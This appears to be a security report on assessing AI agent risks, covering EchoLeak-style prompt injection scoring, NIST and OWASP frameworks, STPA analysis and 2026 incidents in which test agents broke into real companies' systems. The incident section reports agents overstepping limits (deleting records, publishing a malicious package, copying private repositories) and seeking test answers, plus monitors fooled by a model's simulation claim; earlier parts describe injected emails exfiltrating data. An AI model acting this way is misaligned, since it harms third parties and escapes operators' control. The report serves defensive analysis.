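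| Factor | Lower | Higher | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0 | 0.5 | It only answers questions, but the app loads content unasked |
| Natural language | 0.5 | 0.5 | Language drives retrieval, not actions |
| Context | 0.5 | 1 | It draws on mail, files and chats |
| Unpredictability | 0.5 | 1 | Filters existed but failed |
| Opacity | 0.5 | 1 | An answer could conceal the email behind it |
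| Memory | 0.5 | 0.5 | It keeps the chat history |
| Changing identity | 0 | 0.5 | It works with each user's permissions |
| Tools, other agents, self-modification | 0 | 0 | It had read-only access and worked alone |
| **Total** | **2.5** | **5** | |

Aim Labs demonstrated the attack, so the threat multiplier is 0.97. The safeguards failed, so the mitigation factor is 1. The CVSS score is 8.7, which is 1.3 below the maximum of 10. With the lower total, the uplift is 1.3 × 0.25 × 0.97, or 0.32, and the final score is 9.0.

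| CVSS 4.0 assumption | Factor total 2.5 | Factor total 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No user interaction (8.7) | 9.0, critical | 9.3, critical |
| Passive interaction (7.1) | 7.8, high | 8.5, high |

Counting the employee's question as interaction always changes the severity band here, while doubling the factor total never does. The mitigation factor matters even more. An assessor who counted Microsoft's three safeguards as "partial" protection would lower the score from 9.0 to 7.5. The parts of the score specific to AI agents have the least influence, because under the formula they can add little when a flaw is already severe.

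They affect the scores of minor flaws far more. In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal, and the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP advises responding to a large uplift by restricting the agent, for instance by reducing its memory or autonomy, rather than by patching the flaw. This advice is probably the most useful part of AIVSS for a defence plan because it directs the team to a control.

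AIVSS is less convincing as a way to rank fixes. CVSS alone spreads the ten examples across all four severity bands, whereas AIVSS puts seven in critical and three in high. High scores are expected because OWASP chose serious scenarios, but a team with ten such findings would learn little about which to fix first. OWASP warns that its scores show only an order and should not be averaged, yet the formula adds and multiplies ratings that also show only an order. OWASP describes the value of 0.67 for strong protection as provisional, set by consensus without data. It also publishes only one set of ratings for each example, so readers can't tell how far two assessors would differ.

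### From severity to expected loss

Severity describes how bad a successful attack could be, whereas a budget also depends on how often it happens and what it costs. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification for version 4.0 places factors such as harm to reputation outside the score. The usual way to include them is the expected yearly loss:

expected loss = events per year × cost per event

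Huwyler's November 2025 proposal is meant to supply the inputs for such calculations. It sorts AI threats into nine domains, including misuse, poisoning, privacy, unreliable outputs and supply chain, and links each domain to kinds of loss: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal cost and reputation. The analyst turns a threat into a concrete scenario, estimates ranges for its frequency and cost, and runs a simulation to see how large the losses could be. The analyst accounts for controls by reducing the estimated frequency or cost.

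The domains make it easier to discuss flaws like EchoLeak with a finance director, but EchoLeak fits three of them. Prompt injection comes under misuse, leaks of sensitive data under privacy, and data exfiltration under intellectual property. The choice of domain affects the result, because Huwyler describes the impact of misuse as mainly reputational and legal, while EchoLeak's most direct harm would have been to confidentiality. An analyst who entered it under all three would count the same loss three times.

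Huwyler provides no actual frequencies or costs. The paper classifies 133 entries from the AI Incident Database, 81 as misuse and 36 as unreliable outputs, but these are shares of reported incidents, not rates per company. The paper also describes the incidents inconsistently. Its methods section dates them from 2019 to 2025 and lists unreliable outputs and bias as the most common, while its results section covers less than six months of 2025 and ranks misuse first.

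Published exploit forecasts don't fill the gap. As of 16 November 2026, GCVE listed a 7.17% chance that someone would exploit EchoLeak in the next 30 days, higher than for 94% of recorded flaws, although Microsoft had fixed it 18 months earlier. Even for an unfixed flaw, such a forecast estimates the chance of an attack anywhere in the world, not at a particular firm.

A firm therefore has to use its own estimates. Suppose it runs an email assistant with three weaknesses. An outsider could steal data through it, as with EchoLeak. It sometimes puts wrong figures in replies to customers. A flood of long emails could use up its quota and stop it working. The numbers below are invented, except for the CVSS scores. The first CVSS score is Microsoft's for EchoLeak, and the last is the version 3.1 score for a remote attack that only makes a system unavailable.

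| Weakness | CVSS | Events per year | Cost per event | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft by email | 9.3 | 0.05 | $600,000 | $30,000 |
| Wrong figures in replies | None | 20 | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Exhausted quota | 7.5 | 2 | $5,000 | $10,000 |

Data theft ranks first by severity, and wrong figures don't appear in that ranking, though they rank first by expected loss. The firm can estimate how often wrong figures occur by checking a sample of replies, but it has to guess the rate of data theft because no theft has ever happened. If the true rate is anywhere between once in a hundred years and once in five years, the expected loss from theft is between $6,000 and $120,000, and data theft could rank first, second or third.

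The firm can estimate how likely data theft is to belong in each position by assuming that its rate is equally likely to fall within any doubling, such as 0.01 to 0.02 or 0.1 to 0.2. If the other two estimates are exact, data theft has about a 37% chance of belonging first, 46% second and 17% third. Its average expected loss across the range is about $38,000, almost the same as for the wrong figures. The apparent order in the table is therefore little more reliable than chance.

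When the losses don't determine which fix should come first, the cost of each fix can. Blocking the assistant's app from loading outside content might cost $5,000 a year and prevent 90% of thefts. Reddy and Gujral expect such a restriction to stop a zero-click leak, though they did not test this experimentally. Having a person check figures might cost $30,000 and prevent half the errors. A spending cap might cost $500 and prevent 80% of the quota failures.

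| Fix | Loss prevented | Yearly cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block outside content | $27,000 | $5,000 | $22,000 |
| Check figures by hand | $20,000 | $30,000 | −$10,000 |
| Cap spending | $8,000 | $500 | $7,500 |

Blocking outside content now ranks first, although wrong figures cause the larger expected loss. If thefts happen only once in a hundred years, the net benefit of blocking falls to $400, below that of the spending cap, but both fixes are still worth making. The manual check is worthwhile only if errors cost the firm at least $60,000 a year, so the firm should look for a cheaper way to check figures, such as code that compares them with the database.

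An average can also hide a loss that the firm couldn't survive. Huwyler suggests setting reserves at the 95th percentile, the yearly loss that the firm would exceed in only one year in twenty. For data theft alone, that reserve is zero at an estimated 0.05 events per year, because a theft would occur in slightly fewer than one year in twenty, but $600,000 at 0.06. A firm couldn't use its own records to distinguish those rates, so it should check separately whether it could pay for one theft and, if not, limit what the assistant can read.

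## From threats to controls: NIST's profile and overlays

A firm that decides to limit what its email assistant can read must turn that decision into settings that an administrator can apply and an auditor can check. NIST is writing two sets of guidance for this step. The Cyber AI Profile lists results that an organisation should achieve, and the control overlays list measures for achieving them. Both are unfinished, and NIST hasn't yet published the overlays that matter most for an email assistant, which cover generative AI and agents.

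### Outcomes under three aims

The profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework, a voluntary guide to running a security programme, has six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), each divided into outcomes with codes. Under "protect", for instance, outcome PR.AA-05 is that an organisation sets access permissions by policy, enforces and reviews them, and grants each user or program no more access than it needs. The organisation decides how to achieve each outcome.

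*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adds notes on AI to these outcomes under three aims. "Secure" means protecting the organisation's own AI systems and the data and suppliers they depend on. "Defend" means using AI in security work, such as sorting through alerts. "Thwart" means resisting attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails.

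Each outcome has a priority from 1 (high) to 3 ("foundational") for each aim. Keeping an inventory of data is rated 1 for securing AI and for using AI in defence, but 3 for resisting AI-enabled attacks. The difference makes sense because a record of where training data came from can reveal poisoning but does little against a phishing email.

The best notes explain how AI changes a familiar task. For protecting data while a system uses it (PR.DS-10), Megas and colleagues contrast an ordinary database query, which allows tight control over what comes back, with a search by meaning, which returns whatever seems related and is much harder to limit. EchoLeak exploited this kind of search, since Copilot retrieved the attacker's email together with internal material.

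### Controls in the overlays

An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan for flaws. COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) covers five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The overlays are voluntary, and NIST offers them as a starting point.

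The only detailed example so far is an outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop that January. Its two scenarios are software that forecasts equipment failures and software that screens job applicants' CVs. NIST first matches attacks from its AI 100-2 taxonomy to controls, then identifies the controls the organisation should already have and adapts the selection to the scenario. It assumes the organisation has implemented NIST's "moderate baseline", a standard set of controls for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm.

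The outline works through 11 controls and lists 48 more candidates. NIST added guidance to all 11 and suggested values for one, but didn't change the requirement in any of them. This fits the view in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) that AI systems need largely the same controls as other software.

Six of the 11 are outside the moderate baseline, including threat modelling by developers. The baseline calls for a general risk assessment, but an organisation could implement the whole baseline without its developers modelling threats to the AI system.

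Copying the guidance for another control into the overlay for generative AI would be risky. To detect unauthorised commands, NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as software checks for SQL injection. That may work for sensor readings, but an instruction to an email assistant's language model can be any ordinary sentence, which is why David C warned against the comparison with SQL injection.

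### Where both stood in December 2026

Anyone searching for these documents now needs both the old and new names. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The overlays became COSIS on 20 October, and the profile is now the Cyber SI Profile. Documents published before the order keep their old titles.

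In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments", and the December 2025 draft was still the latest version. NIST had planned to release the next draft, the first full one, during 2026. Its roadmap also includes another public workshop, and possibly a second full draft, before the final version.

The overlays are further behind. NIST intended to publish drafts of the general method and the predictive AI volume by the end of June 2026. In early December, the page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the January outline as the newest document. The volume on generative AI is next in the planned order, and the one on agents is last. NIST aims to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. For the agent volume, it can draw on more than 500 responses to a government request for information on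 agent security. Until that volume is published, a company with an email agent has to select and adapt the controls itself.

### What reviewers objected to

Participants at the January workshop supported the profile. NIST reports that they wanted more use cases and more examples involving agents, but also asked NIST to avoid guidelines so specific that they would soon be out of date. NIST could meet both requests by keeping the profile general and publishing dated worked examples separately. Participants also described a common difficulty in testing AI systems and did not settle who should be accountable for the results.

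NIST received more than 1,400 comments at the workshop and in writing. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) deals with two complaints from those comments. One was that the priorities were unclear. Reviewers wanted to know how NIST had chosen them and what it meant when one outcome had different priorities under different aims. The label "foundational" probably added to the confusion, since it sounds essential but marks the lowest priority level.

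NIST prefers to remove the priorities. It argues that a hospital and a shop have different needs, that today's priorities may soon be routine, and that the numbers could conflict with those in another profile. A low priority could also make it harder for a security team to get money for something its organisation badly needs. These are good reasons, but without priorities a small firm gets less help with choosing where to begin. Another option, which NIST did not choose, was to label each outcome by how far AI changes it. That would probably help a small firm more than either keeping or removing the priorities, because it would show where existing security work is no longer enough.

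The draft's treatment of testing supports the reviewers' complaint. Megas and colleagues warn that it can be impossible to predict the effects of changing a model without making the change and testing the result. Yet they give learning from security tests and exercises the lowest priority for securing AI. A firm that followed these priorities would put off finding out whether its other controls work.

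Reviewers also complained that the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which appears beside many outcomes, was ambiguous and could hide places where AI changes the risk. One example is the outcome on using likelihood and impact to set priorities, where the phrase is the entire note on securing AI systems. EchoLeak showed how badly standard scoring can fit an AI assistant. NIST's preferred replacement, "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", is more accurate because it describes what the drafting team found and doesn't tell readers that their usual methods are enough.

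In May 2026, NIST proposed three ways to cover agents: a separate section, notes on every outcome, or notes only where agents make the most difference. Its sample wording would give each agent its own traceable identity and keep passwords and keys in a secure vault instead of in prompts or configuration files. A vault would have helped in the first OpenClaw case, where a researcher read login details from the agent's configuration.

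### One injected email, from threat to remaining risk

The mailbox assistant shows how a team could use the profile and the catalogue together. The codes in the table are NIST's, and the entries for the mailbox are one reasonable way to apply them.

| Step | NIST reference | In the mailbox assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | ID.RA-03 | A stranger's email makes the assistant send out other suppliers' invoices |
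| Vulnerability | ID.RA-01 | The model may follow the email, and its account can open every folder |
| Desired outcome | PR.AA-05, PR.DS-10 | The assistant can reach and send only what the current email requires |
| Controls | AC-06 (least privilege), AC-04 (information flow) | It can open only the sender's folder, and the mail server holds attachments for approval |
| Evidence | ID.IM-02 | Tests of the folder limit, the hold and the clerk |
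| Remaining risk | ID.RA-06 | A named manager accepts what the controls don't stop |

Choosing controls for an outcome takes the most judgement. Megas and colleagues list 12 SP 800-53 controls for PR.AA-05 and 22 for PR.DS-10, 32 in all without duplicates. Some of these cover wireless access and mobile devices, which have nothing to do with a stranger's email. The draft doesn't indicate which of the 32 would stop an injected instruction. A team can find out by tracing the attack through its diagram and looking for controls that ordinary software can enforce between the model and the invoices.

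"Least privilege" needs interpretation too. The clerk might want the assistant to compare prices from two suppliers, which the folder limit would prevent. If the team relaxes the limit for that task, it should do so only when the clerk makes the request, not while the assistant is handling an outsider's email.

The two controls need different kinds of evidence. To check the folder limit, a tester signs in with the assistant's account while it is assigned to one supplier and tries to open other suppliers' folders. The result doesn't depend on the model or on how cleverly an attacker writes, so the team doesn't need to measure a success rate, but it does need to repeat the check whenever someone changes the permissions. The hold on attachments needs a wider test, because an invoice can also leave as a link or as text pasted into the reply, and a server that holds only attached files would miss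 both.

The team has to measure the clerk's approval, on the other hand. Suppose it mixes 50 harmful replies into a month of normal work and the clerk approves four. The measured failure rate is 8%, with a Wilson interval from about 3% to 19%. An attacker can choose a reply that looks routine, so the team should make its planted replies look routine too. NIST's outline includes no test results for any of its controls, so a firm can't get this evidence from it.

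Another risk remains after both controls, besides the hurried clerk and the misleading summary the team had already recorded. If an attacker takes over a real supplier's email account, the assistant will treat the attacker as that supplier and open the supplier's folder. For failures like these, Megas and colleagues recommend an AI-specific incident plan to reduce what the model can access, use the logs to find the problem, and restore an earlier version. The mailbox team should add a step to clear the assistant's memory, because a planted note could otherwise survive the restoration.

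### What existing controls do to the order of work

The overlay method includes comparing identified risks with the controls already in place. Existing controls make a new one cheaper, because the firm may already own the required software, but also less valuable, because they already prevent some of the losses.

The email assistant in the earlier example had an expected yearly loss of $30,000 from data theft. Suppose that requiring approval for attachments prevents 80% of thefts, and that a folder limit prevents 70% of the rest. The limit costs $6,000 a year if the firm has to buy a system for managing permissions, and $1,000 if it already has one. All these figures are invented.

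| What the firm already has | Loss the folder limit prevents | Yearly cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $21,000 | $6,000 | $15,000 |
| Approval only | $4,200 | $6,000 | −$1,800 |
| Approval and a permission system | $4,200 | $1,000 | $3,200 |

The same control is excellent value for one firm and poor value for another, which supports NIST's doubts about setting the same priorities for everyone. The second row, however, depends on the assumption that the approval step and the folder limit fail independently. If the clerk approved almost anything during busy periods, approval would prevent fewer than 80% of thefts and the folder limit would be worth more.

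NIST has asked reviewers whether its assumption of a moderate baseline is sound. Meeting that baseline is demanding for a small company. A company without it would need to implement some of it first, and those ordinary controls might prevent more harm than any controls specific to AI.

### OWASP's table of 51 vulnerabilities

Companies usually answer to more than one framework. A customer may ask about OWASP's list while an auditor works from NIST's catalogue. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), published on 1 September, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, the EU AI Act, and frameworks from NIST and the standards body ISO.

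OWASP suggests using the table to find controls for a particular risk, look for gaps in coverage and build a compliance programme. The table should save a lot of time in finding controls. A team that has confirmed excessive agency in its assistant can look up what each framework recommends and show an auditor that one permission limit meets several requirements.

An entry in the table means that somebody judged a control relevant to a vulnerability. It doesn't mean that the control is enough, that it suits a given company's system, or that the company has set it up properly. A match with ATLAS, which describes attacks and mitigations, is a technical suggestion, whereas a match with the EU AI Act may be a legal obligation.

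References between frameworks also go out of date. Megas and colleagues cite OWASP's "LLM03 Supply Chain", third on the 2025 list, beside PR.AA-05, the outcome on permissions. Excessive agency has been third since August 2026, so a reader who looks up only the code will now find a risk that fits the permissions outcome better than supply chain did. But the same code also appears beside outcomes on managing suppliers, where it now leads to the wrong risk.

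### Which laws and standards require the analysis

Some of this work is compulsory in the European Union. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to identify and manage risks throughout the system's life. This requirement was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so a provider should confirm which date applies to its system. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess systemic risks and carry out adversarial testing since 2 August 2025. An accounts assistant is unlikely to fall into either group. The Cyber Resilience Act will require a cybersecurity risk assessment for most software products sold in the EU from 11 December 2027. ETSI EN 304 223, a voluntary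 European standard for AI security, calls on developers and operators to analyse threats, including attacks specific to AI.

### Coverage and protection

An organisation that reports its coverage of a list of vulnerabilities could mean at least three things: the share that have a listed control, the share for which it has set up controls, or the share for which tests have shown that the controls work. Suppose a company finds a listed control for 46 of OWASP's 51 vulnerabilities (90%), has set up controls for 35 (69%), and has tests showing that the controls work for 14 (27%). Only the 27% figure is evidence of protection.

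An AI system can have a control for a threat and still be vulnerable to it. An organisation could tick prompt injection off a checklist after adopting either of the two prompt-marking defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, but adaptive attacks nearly always got past both.

One problem is that a single catalogue entry, such as prompt injection, stands for an enormous number of attacks. A filter that stops one wording of an injected instruction therefore counts as covering prompt injection, and so does a limit on folder access that applies whatever the wording.

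One weak control can also count as coverage for many techniques. A team that installed only guardrails could report covering 43% of the techniques in MITRE's OpenClaw table, but an attacker who got past the guardrails would face no other control against any of those techniques.

Averages can hide the same problem. In Huang, Halak and Kang's calculations, a coverage report would have shown a clear improvement even though the most dangerous technique was as feasible as before.

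Even an empty entry doesn't always mean there is a gap. It is a good reason to investigate, but the fix may be outside the table, as the software update for OpenClaw's one-click takeover was.

A more useful record would replace each tick with a test result. For the chatbot in the STRIDE-AI study, it would state that markup was removed and emails were tagged, that 15% of 150 attempts with a fixed set of prompts succeeded, and that no adaptive attacks were tried. A manager could then see what the team knows and which test to pay for next. The record should also include the date and model version, because the result may not hold after the next update.

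## Incidents without an attacker: AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026

The mailbox team chose its controls to stop a stranger who sends a malicious email. In 2026, AI agents entered several real companies' systems without any such attacker involved. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability, and nobody had told them to attack those companies.

### What the companies reported

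Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents. In each, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines online. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look.

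OpenAI had limited its agents' network access to a service for installing software packages. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in that service. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test.

Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google confirmed three similar cases on 18 September. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) covers another at Meta.

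| Developer and model | Date in 2026 | Effect outside the test | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Entered third parties' systems | Unintended internet access |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | April–July | Took a company's login details, reached several hundred rows of its data and deleted records | Unintended access; the fictional target shared the company's name |
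| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | April–July | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems; reached a security firm's database | Unintended access |
| Anthropic, research model | April–July | Entered a company's application, then stopped | Unintended access |
| Google, Gemini | May | Entered three companies' systems, then stopped | Unintended access; shared company name |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model | 8–13 July | Gained administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private code repositories | Agents sought test answers and exploited an unknown flaw |
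| Meta, Muse Spark | Confirmed 5 August | Entered one company's systems | Unintended access |

The causes were less varied than they appear in the table. The Anthropic, Google and Meta incidents all happened in tests from one outside supplier, Irregular. The company told Axios that the same security issues caused Google's incident and those at other labs. A Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and the supplier.

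The incidents were also rare. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a search of 141,006 test runs that found six in which an AI agent had entered outside systems. That is about one run in 23,500, so someone who read 100 transcripts at random would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing one of the six.

Anthropic changed its explanation between its two reports. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had re-run parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, and found what it called biased reasoning and recklessness. Mythos 5 continued even when the evidence pointed more clearly to a real target, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped by itself in the original incident but continued the attack in most of the re-runs,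 so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

Newer models do better, but not well enough for a defence plan to rely on them. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far these figures apply outside a simulation.

### Uninstructed actions

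In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA defined this kind of event as an "SI control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for artificial intelligence). In such an incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, including unwritten ones. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so if an injected email makes an assistant send out invoices, that counts as instructed.

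They also distinguish the source of an incident from its target. A control incident is one whose source is the AI system, and a cybersecurity incident is one whose target is a system or its information. The Hugging Face case was both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident.

The definition is harder to apply to the Opus 4.7 case. Anthropic had told the model to attack a company with a certain name, and it attacked a real company with that name. Nobody at Anthropic intended this, but the attack was close to a literal reading of the instruction. The case fits the definition only because the definition also covers unwritten limits.

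These incidents expose weaknesses in several steps of threat analysis. An analyst normally estimates likelihood partly from what an attacker would want, but the agents, not an outsider, chose Hugging Face, because they inferred that it might have the answers to their test. The asset list is also misleading because a test environment full of fictional data contains little worth stealing, and Anthropic concedes that such an environment "may appear to be low-risk". The data flow diagram would omit a company that nobody meant to connect to.

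The AI Incident Database lists OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and one of the harmed parties in the Hugging Face case. A threat model that places defenders inside the boundary and attackers outside it cannot easily represent an organisation with all three roles.

Still, the general idea of a threat is broad enough to cover incidents without an attacker. NIST's 2012 guide already counts human error and equipment failure as threat sources, and an agent acting without instruction could be another. The assumption of an adversary comes mainly from the catalogues and from analysts' habits.

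### What existing catalogues would have flagged

MITRE ATLAS and ATT&CK cover much of what the agents did once they were online, such as using exposed login details to get further into a network. A security team could use those entries to recognise the activity in its logs. But the catalogues organise techniques by an attacker's goals, so they don't prompt a team to ask whether its own test agent might use those techniques.

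STRIDE would have helped in OpenAI's case if the analysts had drawn the agent as an untrusted party, as in the mailbox diagram, because they would then have checked whether the agent could gain extra privileges through the package service. That check protects OpenAI's network directly and Hugging Face only indirectly.

Excessive agency, third on OWASP's 2026 list, closely fits the Anthropic, Google and Meta cases because the models had internet access that their task was not supposed to include. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because the agents legitimately needed to install packages and got the rest of their access through a flaw.

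The entry for rogue agents in OWASP's separate list for agents comes closest to describing the outcome. It would lead a team to consider harm that begins with the agent, but it is so broad that the team could discuss rogue behaviour at length without checking the network settings of a supplier's test machines.

OWASP's supply chain entry covers components that differ from their description. An "offline" test environment with a live internet connection fits, if a team reads the entry broadly enough to include testing services, so the entry might have led a team to the problem sooner. Together, the catalogues covered most of what went wrong, but they gave teams no reason to apply the entries to a test with no attacker and nothing to steal.

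### Starting from losses instead of attackers

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method that can be applied to incidents without an attacker. It comes from Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in complex systems and is used in fields such as aviation. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory behind it: accidents occur when safety constraints are missing or unenforced, or when feedback is missing, wrong or late, even if no component breaks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to a loss.

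Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe four steps:

1. The analyst lists losses, meaning outcomes that would violate something people value, and hazards, the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. The analyst draws who or what controls each part of the system. Control actions run downwards in the diagram and feedback runs upwards.
3. For each control action, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe. It might be unsafe to take the action, to leave it out, to take it too early or too late, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.
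4. The analyst works out why a controller might do this, for example because it has a mistaken picture of the situation, and writes requirements to prevent it.

OpenAI's decisions about when to stop its tests illustrate the third step. OpenAI's later technical report describes an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to a test. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped, so the control action was missing. After a more serious alert, OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The pause was too short, because the agents found another way out the next day. The next halt, on 20 July, was too late, because the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended a week earlier.

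Sorting events this way is easy afterwards. To do so before the incident, an analyst would have had to treat "stop the test" as an action worth examining. STPA makes that likely because its diagram includes the people who run the system. STRIDE's diagram also includes people, but mainly as parties who might impersonate someone or deny what they did.

### The email assistant under both methods

The same questions apply to the accounts mailbox. The losses might be money, suppliers' confidentiality and the clerk's ability to rely on the assistant. The clerk controls the assistant, which controls outgoing mail. All of the examples below can happen without an attacker.

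| Control action | How it becomes unsafe | Example | Would STRIDE raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant sends a reply | Sent when it shouldn't be | One supplier receives another's prices | Yes, as information disclosure |
| Assistant forwards a message | Not done | A supplier's warning about fake invoices never reaches the clerk | Only if someone blocks or deletes the message |
| Assistant sends a reply | Too early | It confirms an order before the clerk corrects the quantity | No |
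| Assistant sends replies | Continues too long | It and another firm's assistant answer each other all night | Yes, as denial of service |
| Clerk stops the assistant | Too late | 200 wrong replies have already gone out | No |

STRIDE clearly points to two of the five, and even for those, an analyst thinking about attackers might not consider an honest mistake. The missing warning could cause the most harm of any row in the table, and a control that blocks suspicious actions would not prevent it, because the harm comes from a failure to act.

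STPA can miss threats too. The table leaves out a stranger posing as a supplier, a false note in the assistant's memory and a missing log, all of which the STRIDE analysis covered. An analyst using STPA would reach the impostor only in the last step, when asking why the assistant might send a reply to the wrong person, and someone with little security experience could easily miss this threat.

A security version, STPA-Sec, also works from losses to their causes. In a presentation on it, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI, 2026) argues that red teams for generative AI attack the model instead of the whole system and give too little attention to real-world harm. Both criticisms apply to a test that counts how often a chatbot departs from its instructions but doesn't check whether any real data leaked.

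### Published uses on generative AI

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the mailbox case. Its example agent resolves calendar clashes and emails the people affected. When a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and reveals the medical appointment to the user's colleagues.

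Doshi et al. start with what people value. The user values privacy, and the user's colleagues value prompt notice of changes. The method restates each value as a loss, then as a requirement, and then as a rule that software outside the model can enforce. One rule keeps information that is private to others out of every email. Another requires an email to every participant after each change, which addresses the harm of failing to notify them.

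They wrote the design as a formal model and had a program search it for violations. Without the rules, the program quickly found ways for private data to leak. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is a strong result for the design, but they have not yet built the software that would enforce it on a working agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If the calendar marked the medical appointment as public, the rules would not stop it from leaking.

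In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company based on public documents. One unsafe action they identified was a stop command that arrives after the agent has already done harm. They traced it to slow decision procedures and to warnings that are delayed or lost before reaching the person in charge. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed a case that looked very similar. The finding is fairly weak as a prediction, since checking whether a command could come too late is a standard part of the method, but it was a useful risk for an AI company to have on its list.

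The same paper shows how analysts' choices can limit STPA. Carlucci and colleagues defined losses from the developer's point of view and left harm to society for a higher-level analysis. A team that defined losses this way for a hacking test could leave out harm to the companies whose systems its agent might enter. Using a method other than STPA, Carlucci and colleagues dropped a scenario in which data leaves through side effects, because it seemed unrealistic under the controls they had assumed. OpenAI's agents got past the company's network controls the following month. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly find different hazards, and they don't rank the ones they found because they lack data on frequency and severity.

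Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to text-to-image models as one of three cases, drawing on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. They found that developers might set a safety filter's threshold badly, receive incomplete safety requirements, or have no way to send feedback to the people who built the dataset. Across the cases, they had to add a cause that traditional STPA doesn't usually consider, in which a system's abilities grow faster than its safeguards. The hacking tests fit that description. However, one person carried out all three analyses, and the study didn't compare the results with another method's.

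*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language model tool that performs safety analysis. The hazards include an unlogged model call, a tampered system description that influences the analysis, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. STRIDE would probably cover the first two, as repudiation and tampering, while STPA adds hazards like the third.

### Would ordinary security have been enough?

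Many security specialists see no need for a new category here. In eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test*, Andrew Chipman of the security firm ProCircular argues that OpenAI should have physically separated the test environment from the internet. Rob Whiteley, chief executive of the software company Coder, doesn't think the case changes what companies should demand from AI agents. Hugging Face also responded as it might have to any break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company replaced the affected credentials, brought in forensic specialists and informed law enforcement.

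This view is right about the controls for most of the incidents. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and the same is presumably true of Google's and Meta's. Physical separation would probably have stopped OpenAI's agents too, if the company had already copied the necessary packages into the environment. OpenAI still considers isolation and least privilege vital, but warns against trusting any single control.

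Isolation is not always possible, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and this time the testers had deliberately given it access. An email assistant cannot be isolated either, because it has to contact outsiders to do its job.

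The usual answer to that problem is to limit the agent's permissions. A post by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) separates whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do once it gets there. Its example is a gym's booking agent whose permissions limited which function it could call but not whose reservation it could change. The folder limit on the mailbox assistant restricts what the agent may do once it has access. It works equally well against an injected instruction and an ordinary mistake, so the team doesn't need to know in advance which one it will face.

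The effectiveness of monitoring depends more on the source of harm. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. But its monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

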